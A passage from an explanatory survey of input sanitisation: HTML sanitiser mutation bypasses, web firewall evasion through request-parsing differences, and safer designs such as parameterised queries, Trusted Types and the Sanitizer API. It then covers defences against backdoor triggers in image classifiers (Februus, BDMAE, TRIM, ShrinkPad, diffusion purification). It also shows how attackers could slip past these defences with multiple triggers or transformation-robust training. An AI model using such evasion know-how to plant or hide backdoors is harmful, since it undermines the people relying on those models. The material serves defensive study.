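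The sanitisers that withstood the attacks stayed safe by preserving less of their input. sanitize-html deletes everything inside a text box, including harmless text a visitor wrote. All eleven sanitisers removed some benign input because they parsed it incorrectly. The similarity scores probably overstate the damage to an ordinary comment, since MutaGen's fragments were deliberately difficult.

Sanitisers sometimes made harmless input dangerous. In the experiment, 19,843 fragments ran a script only after a sanitiser had cleaned them. In one case, DOMPurify correctly treated an image tag with escaped brackets as text, but an old version of jsdom decoded the brackets when it wrote the tree out, which turned the text into a working attack.

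Following the standard perfectly wouldn't have been enough, because browsers parse the same page differently. When a script inserted the fragments, cleaned or uncleaned, into an existing page, about 669,000 of them ran in Chromium and about 498,000 in Firefox, mainly because Firefox didn't follow the rules for embedded drawings and formulas. A few attacks worked only in Firefox. A server usually doesn't know how the visitor's browser will parse the page, so in the terms used earlier, S has to be safe for several versions of M at once. A sanitiser that allows for Firefox's mistake damages the page in other browsers. Klein concludes that a perfectly accurate sanitiser is impossible.

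Klein found a related flaw in HotCRP, the system that many academic security conferences use to review papers. Anyone running a test conference on HotCRP's shared site could have planted a script to steal a visitor's password. Because conferences on that site use the same logins, the password would also have given the attacker access to everything the visitor could see at the other conferences.

### Firewalls in front of applications

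Many sites also have a web application firewall, which inspects each request before it reaches the site. It blocks suspicious requests instead of cleaning them, but it too has to parse the input, and it relies on the application behind it parsing that input the same way. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five popular firewalls and seven web frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build sites.

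Akhavani and colleagues got attacks past firewalls by changing the request around the attack, whereas most evasions disguise the attack itself. They chose attacks so simple that every firewall would normally block them, then made small changes to the rest of the request, sending 373,670 requests in all. One format, for example, divides a form into parts with a separator declared at the top of the request, and an old internet standard allows the sender to declare that separator in pieces. When a request declared one separator normally and another in pieces, a firewall used the first and detected no attack, but the application assembled the pieces, used the second separator and extracted the attack.

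The researchers counted a bypass only if the application could read the attack at the other end. This was a sensible precaution, because firewalls wave through most malformed requests, and more than half of the altered ones would otherwise have counted. After removing duplicates they had 1,207 bypasses:

- 557 in JSON, a common format for structured data
- 351 in multipart forms, which sites use for uploading files
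- 299 in XML, another data format

Each of the 1,207 bypasses is a distinct combination of changes for a particular firewall and framework, so there are far fewer underlying mistakes. The researchers sort the bypasses into 24 classes.

The results show that Amazon's firewall held, although the abstract lists all five firewalls as bypassed. The other four were Cloudflare, Google Cloud Armor, Microsoft Azure and the open-source ModSecurity, all with default settings. Amazon's result suggests that the problem is avoidable, and the researchers built a small program to show this too. It accepts only multipart requests that follow the current standards, and rewrites them in one plain form before they reach the firewall. It rejected 55 of 63 successful attacks, and Cloudflare blocked the other eight after the program rewrote them.

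An attacker also needs a site that accepts one of the vulnerable formats. The researchers looked at the password-reset pages of 100 popular sites and had to exclude about half. Most of the rest used a simpler format, but over 90% of those also accepted a multipart form when the researchers sent one. This sample is only a few dozen sites, but it suggests that attackers can often choose their format.

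### Found, published and patched

Defenders of sanitisers can reply that security software is supposed to improve this way, with researchers finding flaws, maintainers fixing them, and everyone who updates becoming safer. The record supports much of this. Browsers changed after the 2013 work, and maintainers had fixed most of the flaws that Klein and Johns reported by the time their paper appeared. Google paid the *WAFFLED* team a reward, and Microsoft was already moving to newer rules that block the attacks. DOMPurify has automated tests in current and older browsers, a public history of its bypasses, and a security policy that directs anyone who finds a new one to a bug bounty. With default settings and an up-to-date parser, it stopped all 12 million of MutaGen's fragments.

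Patches have often blocked the reported attack without fixing its cause. Klein and Johns note that fixing the misreading behind an attack may require rebuilding the parser, while a maintainer can block the attack without doing so. The 2020 patch overlooked comments. In 2026 GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Dompurify package* recorded that a security fix in DOMPurify 3.4.7 stopped working if a site used a particular method to save its settings. The mistake was in ordinary program logic, so a better parser wouldn't have prevented it. *Compare Versions*, which reproduces DOMPurify's release notes, lists fixes for three more bypasses that worked only under certain conditions, including a mutation attack that depended on a site's settings.

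A fix also has to reach the sites that need it. Browsers update themselves, but the people who run a server usually have to update its software by hand. DOMPurify's developers support only the latest release, and installing it on a server isn't enough, because that doesn't update jsdom. According to DOMPurify's package page, old versions of jsdom can let scripts through even when DOMPurify works correctly. Klein and Johns found projects at Mozilla and Grafana Labs that still used the vulnerable combination after jsdom's developers had fixed it. The two Caja-based sanitisers had no maintainer to send a report to, though one of them had been downloaded 41 million times.

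A list of patched flaws doesn't show how many remain. Klein and Johns could only test samples, so 12 million failed attacks don't prove that loofah is safe. *Opinions are like bugs* (2023) describes an attack that exploits the way loofah reads comments, and traces this behaviour to code written in 2000, when the HTML standard gave no clear guidance on comments that end abruptly. Some of these programs had also received very little testing of this kind. When Klein first ran MutaGen, the parser behind the PHP sanitiser produced an internal error within about ten seconds.

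## What has worked better than cleaning the input?

Some web programs never mix a visitor's text with commands, so they don't have to clean it. Database programmers have the simplest way of keeping the two separate.

### Parameterised queries

Suppose a visitor searches the recipe site for "Shepherd's pie", and the site pastes those words into a database command:

`SELECT * FROM recipes WHERE title = 'Shepherd's pie'`

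The apostrophe ends the title early. Here that only causes an error, but the same gap allows SQL injection. With a parameterised query, also known as a prepared statement, the program sends the command with a placeholder where the title will go:

`SELECT * FROM recipes WHERE title = ?`

The database parses this, which fixes what the command does, and the program supplies "Shepherd's pie" separately. Since the database never parses the visitor's words as SQL, they can contain any characters without being escaped.

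A placeholder can only stand for a value, though, so if visitors can choose which column to sort by, the program has to put the column's name into the command itself. It should take that name from a fixed list.

OWASP currently advises using safe interfaces with parameters to prevent injection, according to rprescottstearns's (2026) summary in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks*. heise's *Awareness for Web Security* describes SQL injection as far less widespread than in the 1990s and 2000s, though parameterised queries may not be the only reason. It persists because programmers can still paste text into commands. SQL injection made up 7.2% of the flaws that Patchstack, a WordPress security company, counted in the first half of 2025. Patchstack blames raw queries and misuse of database libraries.

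### Templates that escape by context

A page sent by a server has no equivalent of the placeholder, because the browser receives the site's markup and the visitor's words as a single text. A template system comes close. The programmer writes the fixed part of the page and leaves gaps:

`<img src="soup.jpg" alt="Photo by {name}">`

The system parses the template, detects that the gap is inside a double-quoted attribute, and applies the right escaping for that position. The visitor who gave her name as `Ann" title="Chef` now gets an odd but harmless photo credit, because her quotation marks reach the browser as `&quot;`. If the programmer moves the gap into a link or a script, the system applies a different escaping routine. Programmers no longer have to remember which characters matter where, which they often got wrong when they escaped text by hand.

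In *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, Wang, Bangert and Kern describe Google's approach to XSS. They count a template system as safe only if programmers can't switch off or alter the escaping. Wang, Guðmundsson and Kotowicz write in *Adopting Trusted Types in Production Web Frameworks to Prevent DOM-Based Cross-Site Scripting* that early web frameworks often protected sites no better than ordinary code did. Angular, a popular framework that began at Google, avoids this by treating every value in a template as untrusted unless the programmer explicitly says otherwise.

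### Trusted Types

Templates don't control what a page's own scripts do after the page loads. If one of those scripts takes an attacker's text from the page's address and puts it into innerHTML, the result is called DOM-based XSS. Browsers have about 60 functions and properties, including innerHTML, that can run text as code.

Google first addressed the problem in its compiler, the program that prepares code for release. From early 2018, the compiler rejected new JavaScript that passed an ordinary string to one of the dangerous functions. Programmers had to use replacements that accept only special types, such as "SafeHtml", and only a few approved functions could create values of those types. One accepts text that the programmer typed into the source code, which an attacker can't change. Others sanitise a string or fill in a template. If none was suitable, a security expert had to review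 the code. The compiler doesn't try to recognise attacks or trace where a string came from, so an attacker gains nothing by disguising an attack.

In one Google product, outsiders reported ten DOM-based XSS flaws in the year before the change, two during the year it took and one in the year after. These numbers are small, and they come from one of the most enthusiastic teams in the company.

But the company-wide figures are also consistent with new code having become safer. Old, exempted code made up a growing share of the reported DOM-based XSS even as the amount of that code shrank. The burden on engineers was also modest. In the first months, Wang and colleagues received fewer than eight exemption requests a week from a company with tens of thousands of engineers.

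Trusted Types moves this check into the browser. A site switches it on with a header, an instruction sent with the page. If a script then gives a plain string to one of the guarded functions, the browser raises an error instead of running or inserting the string. The script must first pass the string through a policy, a function written by the site's programmers that returns a trusted value. A policy might run DOMPurify. Security reviewers can then concentrate on the policies instead of reading the whole program.

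Many programs need few policies. When Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor adopted Trusted Types, a checking tool found 108 violations in nearly a million lines of code, and programmers could easily fix 75% of them without writing a policy.

Kotowicz (2021) reports in *Trusted Types* that Google had moved 130 services to the new system and had seen no DOM-based XSS in them since. He gives no earlier count for the same services, so the size of the fall is unknown. Google also reviewed confirmed DOM-based XSS reports from its bug bounty programme and estimated that Trusted Types would have prevented at least 61% of them. The rest came from bugs in HTML sanitisers, design problems in the older AngularJS framework, and old code that Google had exempted.

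According to a footnote, sanitiser bugs caused more than half of the DOM-based XSS in the period. This is hard to reconcile with the 61%, because if Trusted Types doesn't stop sanitiser bugs, it could have prevented fewer than half of all cases. Kotowicz may have meant more than half of the cases that would have remained. If so, and if Trusted Types would have stopped exactly 61%, sanitiser bugs caused between 20% and 39% of the total.

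### Content Security Policy

Content Security Policy (CSP) is a backup defence for when an attacker has already got markup into the page. The server sends the browser a list of rules about which scripts may run. In the strictest common form, the server generates a random code for each page view and puts it both in the rules and on each of its own script tags. The browser runs only scripts that carry the code. An attacker can't guess the code, so an injected script doesn't run, although the flaw that let it in is still there.

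CSP works fairly well when the server has inserted the attacker's text, but Kotowicz considers it a poor fit for DOM-based XSS, where the harm comes through one of the site's own approved scripts. CSP can forbid `eval`, a function that runs a string as code, but many sites rely on it. In one group of web applications that researchers tested, 70% used `eval` in their own code and 78% used it through third-party code.

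According to Report URI, which cites the HTTP Archive's Web Almanac, 21.9% of sites had a CSP in 2025, up from 18.5% in 2024. A loose policy may do little against XSS, so the share of sites with useful protection is probably lower.

### A sanitiser inside the browser

A recipe site that lets visitors use bold tags in comments still needs a sanitiser. With DOMPurify, a programmer usually writes one line to clean the comment and another to insert the cleaned text into the page. Braun's *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* explains why the browser's own Sanitizer API replaces both with a single call. The programmer calls `setHTML` on the element where the comment will go. The browser then parses the comment into a tree for that position, removes anything dangerous and inserts the tree directly.

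The same parser handles both checking and display, so there is no parser differential. Mutation attacks depend on a second parse, and there isn't one here. The danger could return if a program later reads the comment out as text and inserts it somewhere else.

According to MDN's *Element*, a reference page for developers, the API's `setHTML` method always removes scripts, frames and attributes that run code, even if the programmer's settings allow them.

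Firefox was the first browser to ship the standardised Sanitizer API, in February 2026, according to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*. By August, web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* listed support in Firefox, Chrome and Edge, but not Safari. Web Platform DX's *Sanitizer API* had still marked Chrome and Edge as unsupported in June, possibly because its entry covers more than `setHTML`.

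Sources also disagree about Trusted Types in Firefox. URIports' *Beyond script-src* says Firefox was the last major browser to add support, in early 2026, but Can I use's *Trusted Types for DOM manipulation* listed the feature as off by default in Firefox in April. The table follows web.dev for the Sanitizer API and Can I use for Trusted Types in Firefox and Safari.

| Browser | Sanitizer API | Trusted Types |
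|---|---|---|
| Chrome | From version 146 | From version 83 |
| Edge | From version 146 | From version 83 |
| Firefox | From version 148 | Off by default |
| Safari | Not supported | From version 26 |

None of this helps a server that cleans comments before storing them, and Hong, a software developer, thinks cleaning is more common on servers than in browsers.

### Accepting only a simple language

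Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, starts with the design of the input. In *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (Farrow, 2020), Bratus, a computer scientist who helped found LangSec, compares a parser with a bridge. An engineer designs a bridge for a known range of wind speeds, but a parser has to cope with any input an attacker can invent. The parser is safe only if its programmer can predict what it will do with every input, which may be impossible for a complicated format.

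LangSec's answer is to define a simple grammar, check the whole input against it before doing anything else, and reject whatever doesn't fit. The recipe site could use this grammar for comments:

- A comment is a sequence of zero or more pieces.
- A piece is either a single character other than `<`, `>` or `&`, or a comment between `<b>` and `</b>`.

The comment `I <b>love</b> this soup` fits, but a comment with a script tag or an unclosed bold tag doesn't. The site rejects comments that don't fit instead of repairing them, so two programs can't repair the same comment differently.

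This grammar is context-free, which roughly means that a program can check input against it using a fixed set of rules and a stack that tracks open tags. Bratus calls such grammars a "sweet spot" because mathematicians have good tools for reasoning about them. If only one rule can apply at each step of parsing, an algorithm can decide whether two such grammars accept the same inputs, which no algorithm can do for all context-free grammars.

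Many real formats are harder to handle safely. Farrow mentions Heartbleed, a flaw in software for encrypting web traffic. The message format contained two lengths, and the software checked one but used the other.

Bratus supports his case with examples of flaws but gives no before-and-after figures. Akhavani and colleagues provide better evidence, because they put a strict request checker in front of web firewalls and tested it against working attacks. But a strict grammar is practical only where senders can be expected to follow it. If a site discards a visitor's comment because of a missing tag, the visitor may not write another.

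### How common are the old flaws now?

Google's *Secure by Design* reports that the company cut critical web flaws such as XSS by more than a factor of ten while its number of applications grew. Hundreds of applications built on its most protected frameworks together had less than one XSS report a year over three years. These frameworks combine eleven measures against injection, including contextual templates, Trusted Types and CSP, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

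Elsewhere the old flaws are still common. MITRE, a US non-profit, ranks XSS first and SQL injection second in the latest edition of its annual list, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). The ranking combines the number of publicly recorded flaws of each type with their average severity. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), XSS records rose by over 3,000 in a year and SQL injection records by almost 1,000. Part of the increase comes from better record-keeping and more records overall, so it doesn't prove that websites became less safe.

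OWASP's 2025 list puts injection, a category that includes both XSS and SQL injection, in fifth place, down from third in 2021. OWASP's list and MITRE's measure different things. The most common flaws aren't necessarily the ones attackers exploit most. MITRE's list links XSS to seven vulnerabilities known to have been exploited and SQL injection to four, compared with 20 for operating-system command injection, which ranks ninth.

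WordPress plugins help to explain the gap between Google and everyone else. Wordfence's *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 736 XSS flaws and 147 SQL injection flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, and most of the quarter's flaws of all types were in plugins. Google can make its compiler reject unsafe code from every engineer, but nobody has that power over thousands of independent plugin authors. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also attributes the persistence of such flaws more to failures of organisational culture than to technical difficulty.

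### Old code, rich text and mistakes

Even Google couldn't rewrite all its code at once, so it automatically exempted old code to let existing programs still compile. By the end of 2020, less than 1% of its JavaScript files had an exemption. Some older software can't be adapted. Switching on Trusted Types would break AngularJS entirely, so Kotowicz advises moving to another framework. In 2021, only about 3% of page views in Chrome used the header that makes the browser check for trusted values.

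Text that has to keep some markup is harder to make safe. Trusted Types can force a script to send a comment through a sanitiser, but it can't make the sanitiser correct. Bentkowski, who found one of the DOMPurify bypasses, warns in PortSwigger's *Internal deployment has nullified elusive, complex threat since 2019* that a policy may contain a mistake or use "an HTML sanitizer with a bypass".

Programmers can also defeat the protection by accident or out of impatience. The browser doesn't check what a policy does, so a default policy that approves every string removes all the errors but protects nothing. Wang and colleagues mention this in their Angular study as an easy way to become compatible without becoming safer. An outside library can also create its own unsafe policy. CSP can restrict which policies a page creates, but Google hadn't yet turned that restriction on in 2021 and relied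 on checking the code beforehand.

### Separate the data or share the parser

The most successful measures keep data apart from code, or make the checker (S) and the interpreter (M) the same program. A parameterised query gives the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so M no longer needs an S to protect it. A contextual template fixes the page's structure before the visitor's text arrives, and escapes the text to keep it from changing that structure. When a site needs to keep visitors' markup, the Sanitizer API puts S inside M, so the browser displays the same tree that it checked.

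## How does a defence find a trigger and paint over it?

Image classifiers have no equivalent of the parameterised query, because a trigger reaches the model in the same grid of pixels as the rest of the picture. A defence therefore has to find the trigger before it can remove it.

Februus (Doan and colleagues, 2020), BDMAE (2023) and TRIM (2026) look for a small region of the image that controls the model's answer, then repaint that region, a step called inpainting. BDMAE and TRIM work without access to the model's internals.

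### Measuring influence

A patch trigger has to outweigh the rest of the image to change a classifier's answer, so a defence can look for it by measuring how much each region influences that answer. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses this to detect attacks that occupy one small, continuous part of an image and can be reused on other images. It locates the suspicious part with Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap of the regions that influenced the classifier's answer.

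The later layers of many image classifiers produce feature maps, which are coarse grids of numbers showing where the network detected a particular pattern. For each map, Grad-CAM calculates how much the predicted class's score would change if each value rose slightly, and uses the average of these results as the map's weight. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps and sets negative totals to zero to produce a heatmap. If two maps have the values 4 and 1 at some position, and their weights are 0.5 and −0.3, the heat there is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7.

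Harmless parts of a picture also influence the model's output. In one face-recognition example, the heatmap covered both the trigger and the person's face. SentiNet therefore pasted each suspicious region onto a set of clean images and counted how often the model switched to the suspect label. It also tested a noise patch of the same shape, because a large region can confuse a model just by covering the object. If the region changed many labels and the noise did not, the region was probably malicious. SentiNet only raised an alarm, so the user still had no label for the image.

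### Februus: cut out the hottest region

Februus uses the same heatmap to repair the image. It scales the heat to run from 0 to 1, cuts out everything above a threshold and fills the hole with a neutral colour. It does this to every image, with no pasting test, so it also cuts pieces out of clean ones. The holes lowered the model's accuracy by as much as 10% when they were left unrepaired.

A generative adversarial network repairs the image. One part, the generator, fills holes, while two others learn to tell filled images from real ones, one by examining the whole picture and the other only the filled patch. Doan and colleagues trained the network on unlabelled pictures with grey boxes of random sizes in random places, since they couldn't know where a trigger would be.

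A lower threshold removes more of the image, and so more of any trigger, but also more of the object. For each task, the researchers set the threshold as low as they could while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out test images below two percentage points. They used 0.5 for Belgian traffic signs, 0.7 for CIFAR-10 and for faces, and 0.8 for German traffic signs.

Februus therefore needs the model's internal values and gradients, some labelled test images and a supply of unlabelled ones. It also needs the trigger to be fairly small and to be the part of the image that most influences the model's prediction. On German traffic signs, accuracy began to fall once the trigger covered more than 14% of the image. At 25%, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time, but accuracy was down to 80.61% because the generator had to fill in a quarter of the image.

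Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, later found Februus sensitive to both the threshold and the network. They replaced Grad-CAM with two newer variants to suit more complex networks. With one variant and a single coloured pixel as the trigger on CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.6 cut the ASR to 0.9% but also cut clean accuracy from 93.7% to 74.7%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 brought clean accuracy back to 90.8%, but the ASR rose to 29.5%. The same variant gave a recovered accuracy of 91.2% on a small network like the one in the original experiments, and 77.5% on VGG16, a larger network.

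### BDMAE: hide parts of the image and compare

Someone who reaches a model through an online service can't draw a heatmap, but can cover part of an image and check whether the label changes. Udeshi, Peng and colleagues (2019) proposed an early defence that does this, NEO, in *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning*. Sun and colleagues object that a large image has far too many places to put the cover, and that an irregular trigger may still work when partly covered.

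BDMAE uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to restore pictures with missing pieces. The autoencoder divides an image into a grid of 14 × 14 squares. BDMAE hides 147 of the 196 squares (75%), and the autoencoder fills them in from the rest. The result usually still shows the same object. A trigger has nothing to do with the object, so if BDMAE hides it, the autoencoder is unlikely to put it back.

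BDMAE does this with 25 random masks and gives every square two scores:

- The image score measures how much the restored square differs from the original. It is 1 minus a standard measure of structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern.
- The label score is the share of the 25 masks that both hid the square and changed the model's label.

Each score can detect triggers that the other misses. A one-pixel trigger hardly affects the image score, but hiding it changes the label. A random mask often leaves part of a large trigger showing, so the label may not change, but the restored squares look very different.

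The label score doesn't separate squares with the trigger from clean squares very well. Suppose a trigger fits inside one square and hiding it always changes the label. About three-quarters of the masks hide that square, so its label score is about 0.75. Three-quarters of those masks also hide any given clean square, so that square scores about 0.56.

To widen the gap, BDMAE refines each score over ten rounds, using only the most suspicious squares. In each round it hides half of them, favouring squares that touch one another because triggers are usually continuous. If the label changes, BDMAE adds 0.05 to the scores of the hidden squares and subtracts 0.05 from the scores of the other suspicious squares. If the label stays the same, it does the reverse.

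Finally, BDMAE averages the two scores and repaints the squares whose average is above a threshold. It does this with five thresholds, initially 0.6, 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4, and blends the results. If the lowest threshold would select more than a quarter of the grid, BDMAE raises all five.

With these settings, the model has to classify nearly fifty versions of each image, but the defence needs only the predicted labels. It needs no extra images because the autoencoder is already trained. Yu and colleagues measured a running time of about 0.21 seconds per 256 × 256 pixel image on a data-centre graphics card.

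Sun and colleagues state that BDMAE is for local triggers, and its limit of a quarter of the grid builds in this restriction. When BDMAE fails to find a trigger, it may change the image very little. Yu and colleagues point out that the "cleaned" image can then look almost identical to the original and still contain the trigger.

### TRIM: remove one region at a time

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's defence, TRIM, also needs only the model's labels. It uses the Segment Anything Model instead of a fixed grid to outline objects and their parts, without needing a description of them. In a photo of a traffic sign, for example, it may outline each letter, the pole and a sticker. TRIM discards tiny regions and merges those that overlap heavily.

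Next it repaints one region at a time, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. For small images such as those in CIFAR-10, it fills the region with a weighted average of nearby pixels. For larger images, it uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to create a plausible replacement.

The decision rule is short. Let f be the protected model, x the original image and x<sub>i</sub> the same image with only region i repainted. Then:

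- y<sub>0</sub> = f(x) is the original label.
- y<sub>i</sub> = f(x<sub>i</sub>) is the label after repainting region i.
- d<sub>i</sub> = 1 if y<sub>i</sub> differs from y<sub>0</sub>, and d<sub>i</sub> = 0 if it doesn't.

TRIM flags every region with d<sub>i</sub> = 1. It then repaints all the flagged regions together in the original image and gives the result to the model for a final label.

In one of the paper's examples, a yellow square makes the model label a cassette player as a tench, a fish. Repainting a computer mouse, a sheet of paper or the base of a monitor doesn't change the label. When TRIM repaints the yellow square, the label changes to "cassette player".

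A changed label shows that a region matters, but not that it is malicious. Repainting the main object in a clean picture would also change the label. TRIM can't use SentiNet's pasting test, which needs clean images, because TRIM assumes that the defender has none. Instead, it leaves out any region that covers more than 25% of the picture, on the grounds that a region that big is probably the main object or the background.

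The researchers chose 0.25 by experiment. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 7.5% with a limit of 0.1, which excluded some triggers. It was about 2% with limits of 0.2 and 0.3, and rose to 8.5% with no limit. The rise with no limit is harder to explain, because a looser limit still allows TRIM to test small regions.

Repainting too much lowers accuracy on clean images. In another experiment, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy varied a setting that controls what proportion of the candidate regions TRIM selects for cleaning. On part of ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the model's clean accuracy was 79.11% without the defence, 78.5% with the setting at 0.15, and 38.2% with it at 0.50.

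### A memory for regions

Testing every region is slow, so TRIM keeps a cache of regions it has already classified, with harmless regions in one list and triggers in another. A separate network turns each region into a list of numbers, z, that describes its appearance. The similarity between two regions is exp(−γ‖z<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>j</sub>‖²), which is 1 for identical descriptions and falls towards 0 as the descriptions become more different, at a rate set by the constant γ. If a new region's similarity to a stored one exceeds 0.9, TRIM can reuse the stored classification without repainting or testing the new region.

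After 1,000 images, only 10.23% of candidate regions in CIFAR-10 and 27.66% in ImageNet-10 still needed repainting. But in a test on part of ImageNet-10, lowering the cut-off for a match from 0.95 to 0.80 reduced clean accuracy from 73.1% to 24.9%, presumably because TRIM mistook harmless regions for known triggers and painted over them without testing them.

It isn't clear how long TRIM takes on larger images. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 5.87 seconds per reconstruction with Stable Diffusion, and about 50 regions per image. Repainting each region separately at that speed would take almost five minutes. However, they give a total of about seven seconds per image. Both figures could be right if TRIM repaints many regions at once or skips most of them. A simpler inpainting tool takes 0.02 seconds.

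### Five regions, one trigger or two

Suppose a backdoored model labels a photograph of a stop sign "speed limit". The sign has a yellow square and a blue sticker on it. TRIM starts with an empty cache and divides the photograph into five regions. In the first case, only the yellow square is a trigger. In the second, both are triggers, and either alone is enough to produce "speed limit".

| Region repainted | Share of image | Label if only the square is a trigger | Label if both are triggers |
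|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.40 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Stop sign | 0.30 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Road | 0.20 | Speed limit (d = 0) | Speed limit (d = 0) |
| Blue sticker | 0.06 | Speed limit (d = 0) | Speed limit (d = 0) |
| Yellow square | 0.04 | Stop (d = 1) | Speed limit (d = 0) |

The sky and the sign are over the 0.25 limit, so TRIM tests only the other three regions. In the first case, it flags the yellow square, repaints it and gets the right label. In the second, either the square or the blue sticker is enough to keep the label unchanged when TRIM repaints the other. TRIM therefore flags nothing and returns the original image, and the final label is still "speed limit".

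Repainting the square and the sticker together would have changed the label, but TRIM tests only one region at a time. Testing every pair would take little computation here, since three regions make only three pairs. But an image with 50 candidate regions has 1,225 pairs, and an attacker could get past pairwise testing by using three triggers.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy concede this limitation when an image is unlike any TRIM has processed before and repainting any one trigger alone doesn't change the label. They are more hopeful about cases where one trigger is stronger than the other. Repainting the stronger one does change the label, so TRIM can store it and concentrate on the remaining regions when it appears again. But in the first such image, the weaker trigger may remain and control the label. TRIM doesn't repeat its tests on the cleaned image, so it shares some of the weakness of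 a single-pass text filter.

The paper is also inconsistent about how TRIM handles several triggers. Its main text describes repainting all the flagged regions together, but an appendix describes removing only the first trigger detected. In the researchers' test with two separate triggers on CIFAR-10, TRIM cut the ASR from 91.56% to 3.45%, though they caution that other combinations may not give the same result.

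The example also shows how much depends on the area limit. If the picture had neither the square nor the sticker, and the sign filled 0.20 of it instead of 0.30, the model would correctly answer "stop", but TRIM would now test the sign. Repainting the sign would change the label, so TRIM would flag it and paint over it.

According to the paper's abstract, TRIM makes no assumptions about a trigger's type, shape or location. But its rule works only if the segmentation isolates the trigger, the trigger covers no more than a quarter of the picture, and the label changes when that one region is removed.

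### Results on patch triggers

| Defence | Images | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy before and after | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Februus | CIFAR-10 | 100% to 0.25% | 90.79% to 90.18% | 90.08% |
| Februus | German signs | 100% to 0.00% | 96.78% to 95.13% | 96.64% |
| Februus | Faces | 100% to 0.00% | 91.86% to 91.79% | 91.78% |
| BDMAE | CIFAR-10 | 100% to 0.5% | 93.7% to 93.1% | 92.3% |
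| BDMAE | ImageNet, ten classes | 89.2% to 3.9% | 89.5% to 83.9% | 83.7% |
| TRIM | CIFAR-10 | 97.17% to 3.30% | 91.29% to 87.22% | Shown only in a chart |
| TRIM | ImageNet, ten classes | 96.03% to 5.98% | 85.12% to 78.68% | Shown only in a chart |

These figures come from each defence's own inventors and can't be used to rank the defences, because the protected models and the triggers differed. On CIFAR-10, Februus was tested on a flower trigger of 8 × 8 pixels, and BDMAE and TRIM on 3 × 3 patches. On ImageNet, the BDMAE figures are averages over six triggers, and its ten classes aren't the same as TRIM's.

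BDMAE's result on small images has held up when tested by other researchers. Yu and colleagues tested it against a patch on CIFAR-10 and measured an ASR of 0.66%, while clean accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 87.00%.

All three defences do well against the patches they were designed for. Clean images are the bigger problem, especially large, detailed ones. On 100 ImageNet classes, BDMAE reduced the model's accuracy on clean images from 82.3% to 69.5%, which is lower than the 73.9% it reached on images that had carried a trigger. With Februus, accuracy on German traffic signs was also lower for clean images (95.13%) than for images that had carried a trigger (96.64%).

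This is probably because a trigger draws the search away from the object. Without a trigger, the most influential part of the picture is often the object itself, so the defence paints over some of it. Sun and colleagues add that the autoencoder's restorations of large images can differ a lot from the originals in their details, which raises the image scores of harmless squares.

Users would lose accuracy on clean images even if nobody had tampered with their model. When Sun and colleagues ran BDMAE on a model with no backdoor, trained on the same 100 classes, its accuracy fell from 82.7% to 69.8%.

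## How does a defence regenerate the whole image?

Some triggers, such as a blended pattern or a slight warp, cover the whole image, so a defence that looks for one small region can't find them. Other defences damage the entire image to try to break any trigger in it, without searching for the trigger first. Most of them then use a model of natural images to restore what the damage removed.

### Shrink the image and move it

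ShrinkPad damages the image without regenerating it. It shrinks the image slightly, then pads it back to full size with black, leaving the smaller picture in a random position. A model with a patch backdoor has usually been trained on many images with the same mark in the same place. After ShrinkPad, the yellow square on the stop sign covers different pixels and may no longer match the pattern the model learned. Blurring can also prevent a match, because it mixes the mark's colours with those around it.

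The drawback is that the model has to classify a smaller, displaced picture. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.24% to 84.51%. Yu and colleagues tested a similar patch on the same dataset and measured a larger fall, from 88.41% to 57.99%, perhaps because they used more padding or trained their model differently.

An attacker can also train the model on transformed images, so that it recognises the trigger after a change in size or position. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues found that ShrinkPad lowered such a model's clean accuracy by only about three points, but the trigger still worked nearly every time. The training had apparently taught the model to handle both clean and triggered images after they were transformed. Simple transformations are still attractive because they are fast, and *Lite-BD* (2026) returns to them, applying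 several in stages.

### Add noise, then remove it

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates pictures by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to natural images and the network learns to estimate it. After t steps of added noise, an image x<sub>0</sub> has become

x<sub>t</sub> = √ᾱ<sub>t</sub> x<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − ᾱ<sub>t</sub>) ε

where ε is random noise and ᾱ<sub>t</sub> falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. When ᾱ<sub>t</sub> is 0.64, for example, the result is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

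A defence can start a diffusion model partway through its denoising process, by adding some noise to the incoming image and letting the model remove it. *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) explains why this might work. Faces, cars and buildings are common in a diffusion model's training data, whereas mosaic patches and coloured noise are rare, so the model should restore the object and leave out the trigger.

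How much noise this takes depends on how much the trigger changes the image. Suppose x is a clean image and y is the same image with a trigger. If a defence adds the same amount of noise to both, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easy they still are to tell apart, is

ᾱ<sub>t</sub>‖x − y‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ<sub>t</sub>))

where ‖x − y‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. This falls towards zero as the noise increases. Yang, Jia and colleagues, in *SampDetox*, prove a more general version and use it as the theoretical basis for their defence.

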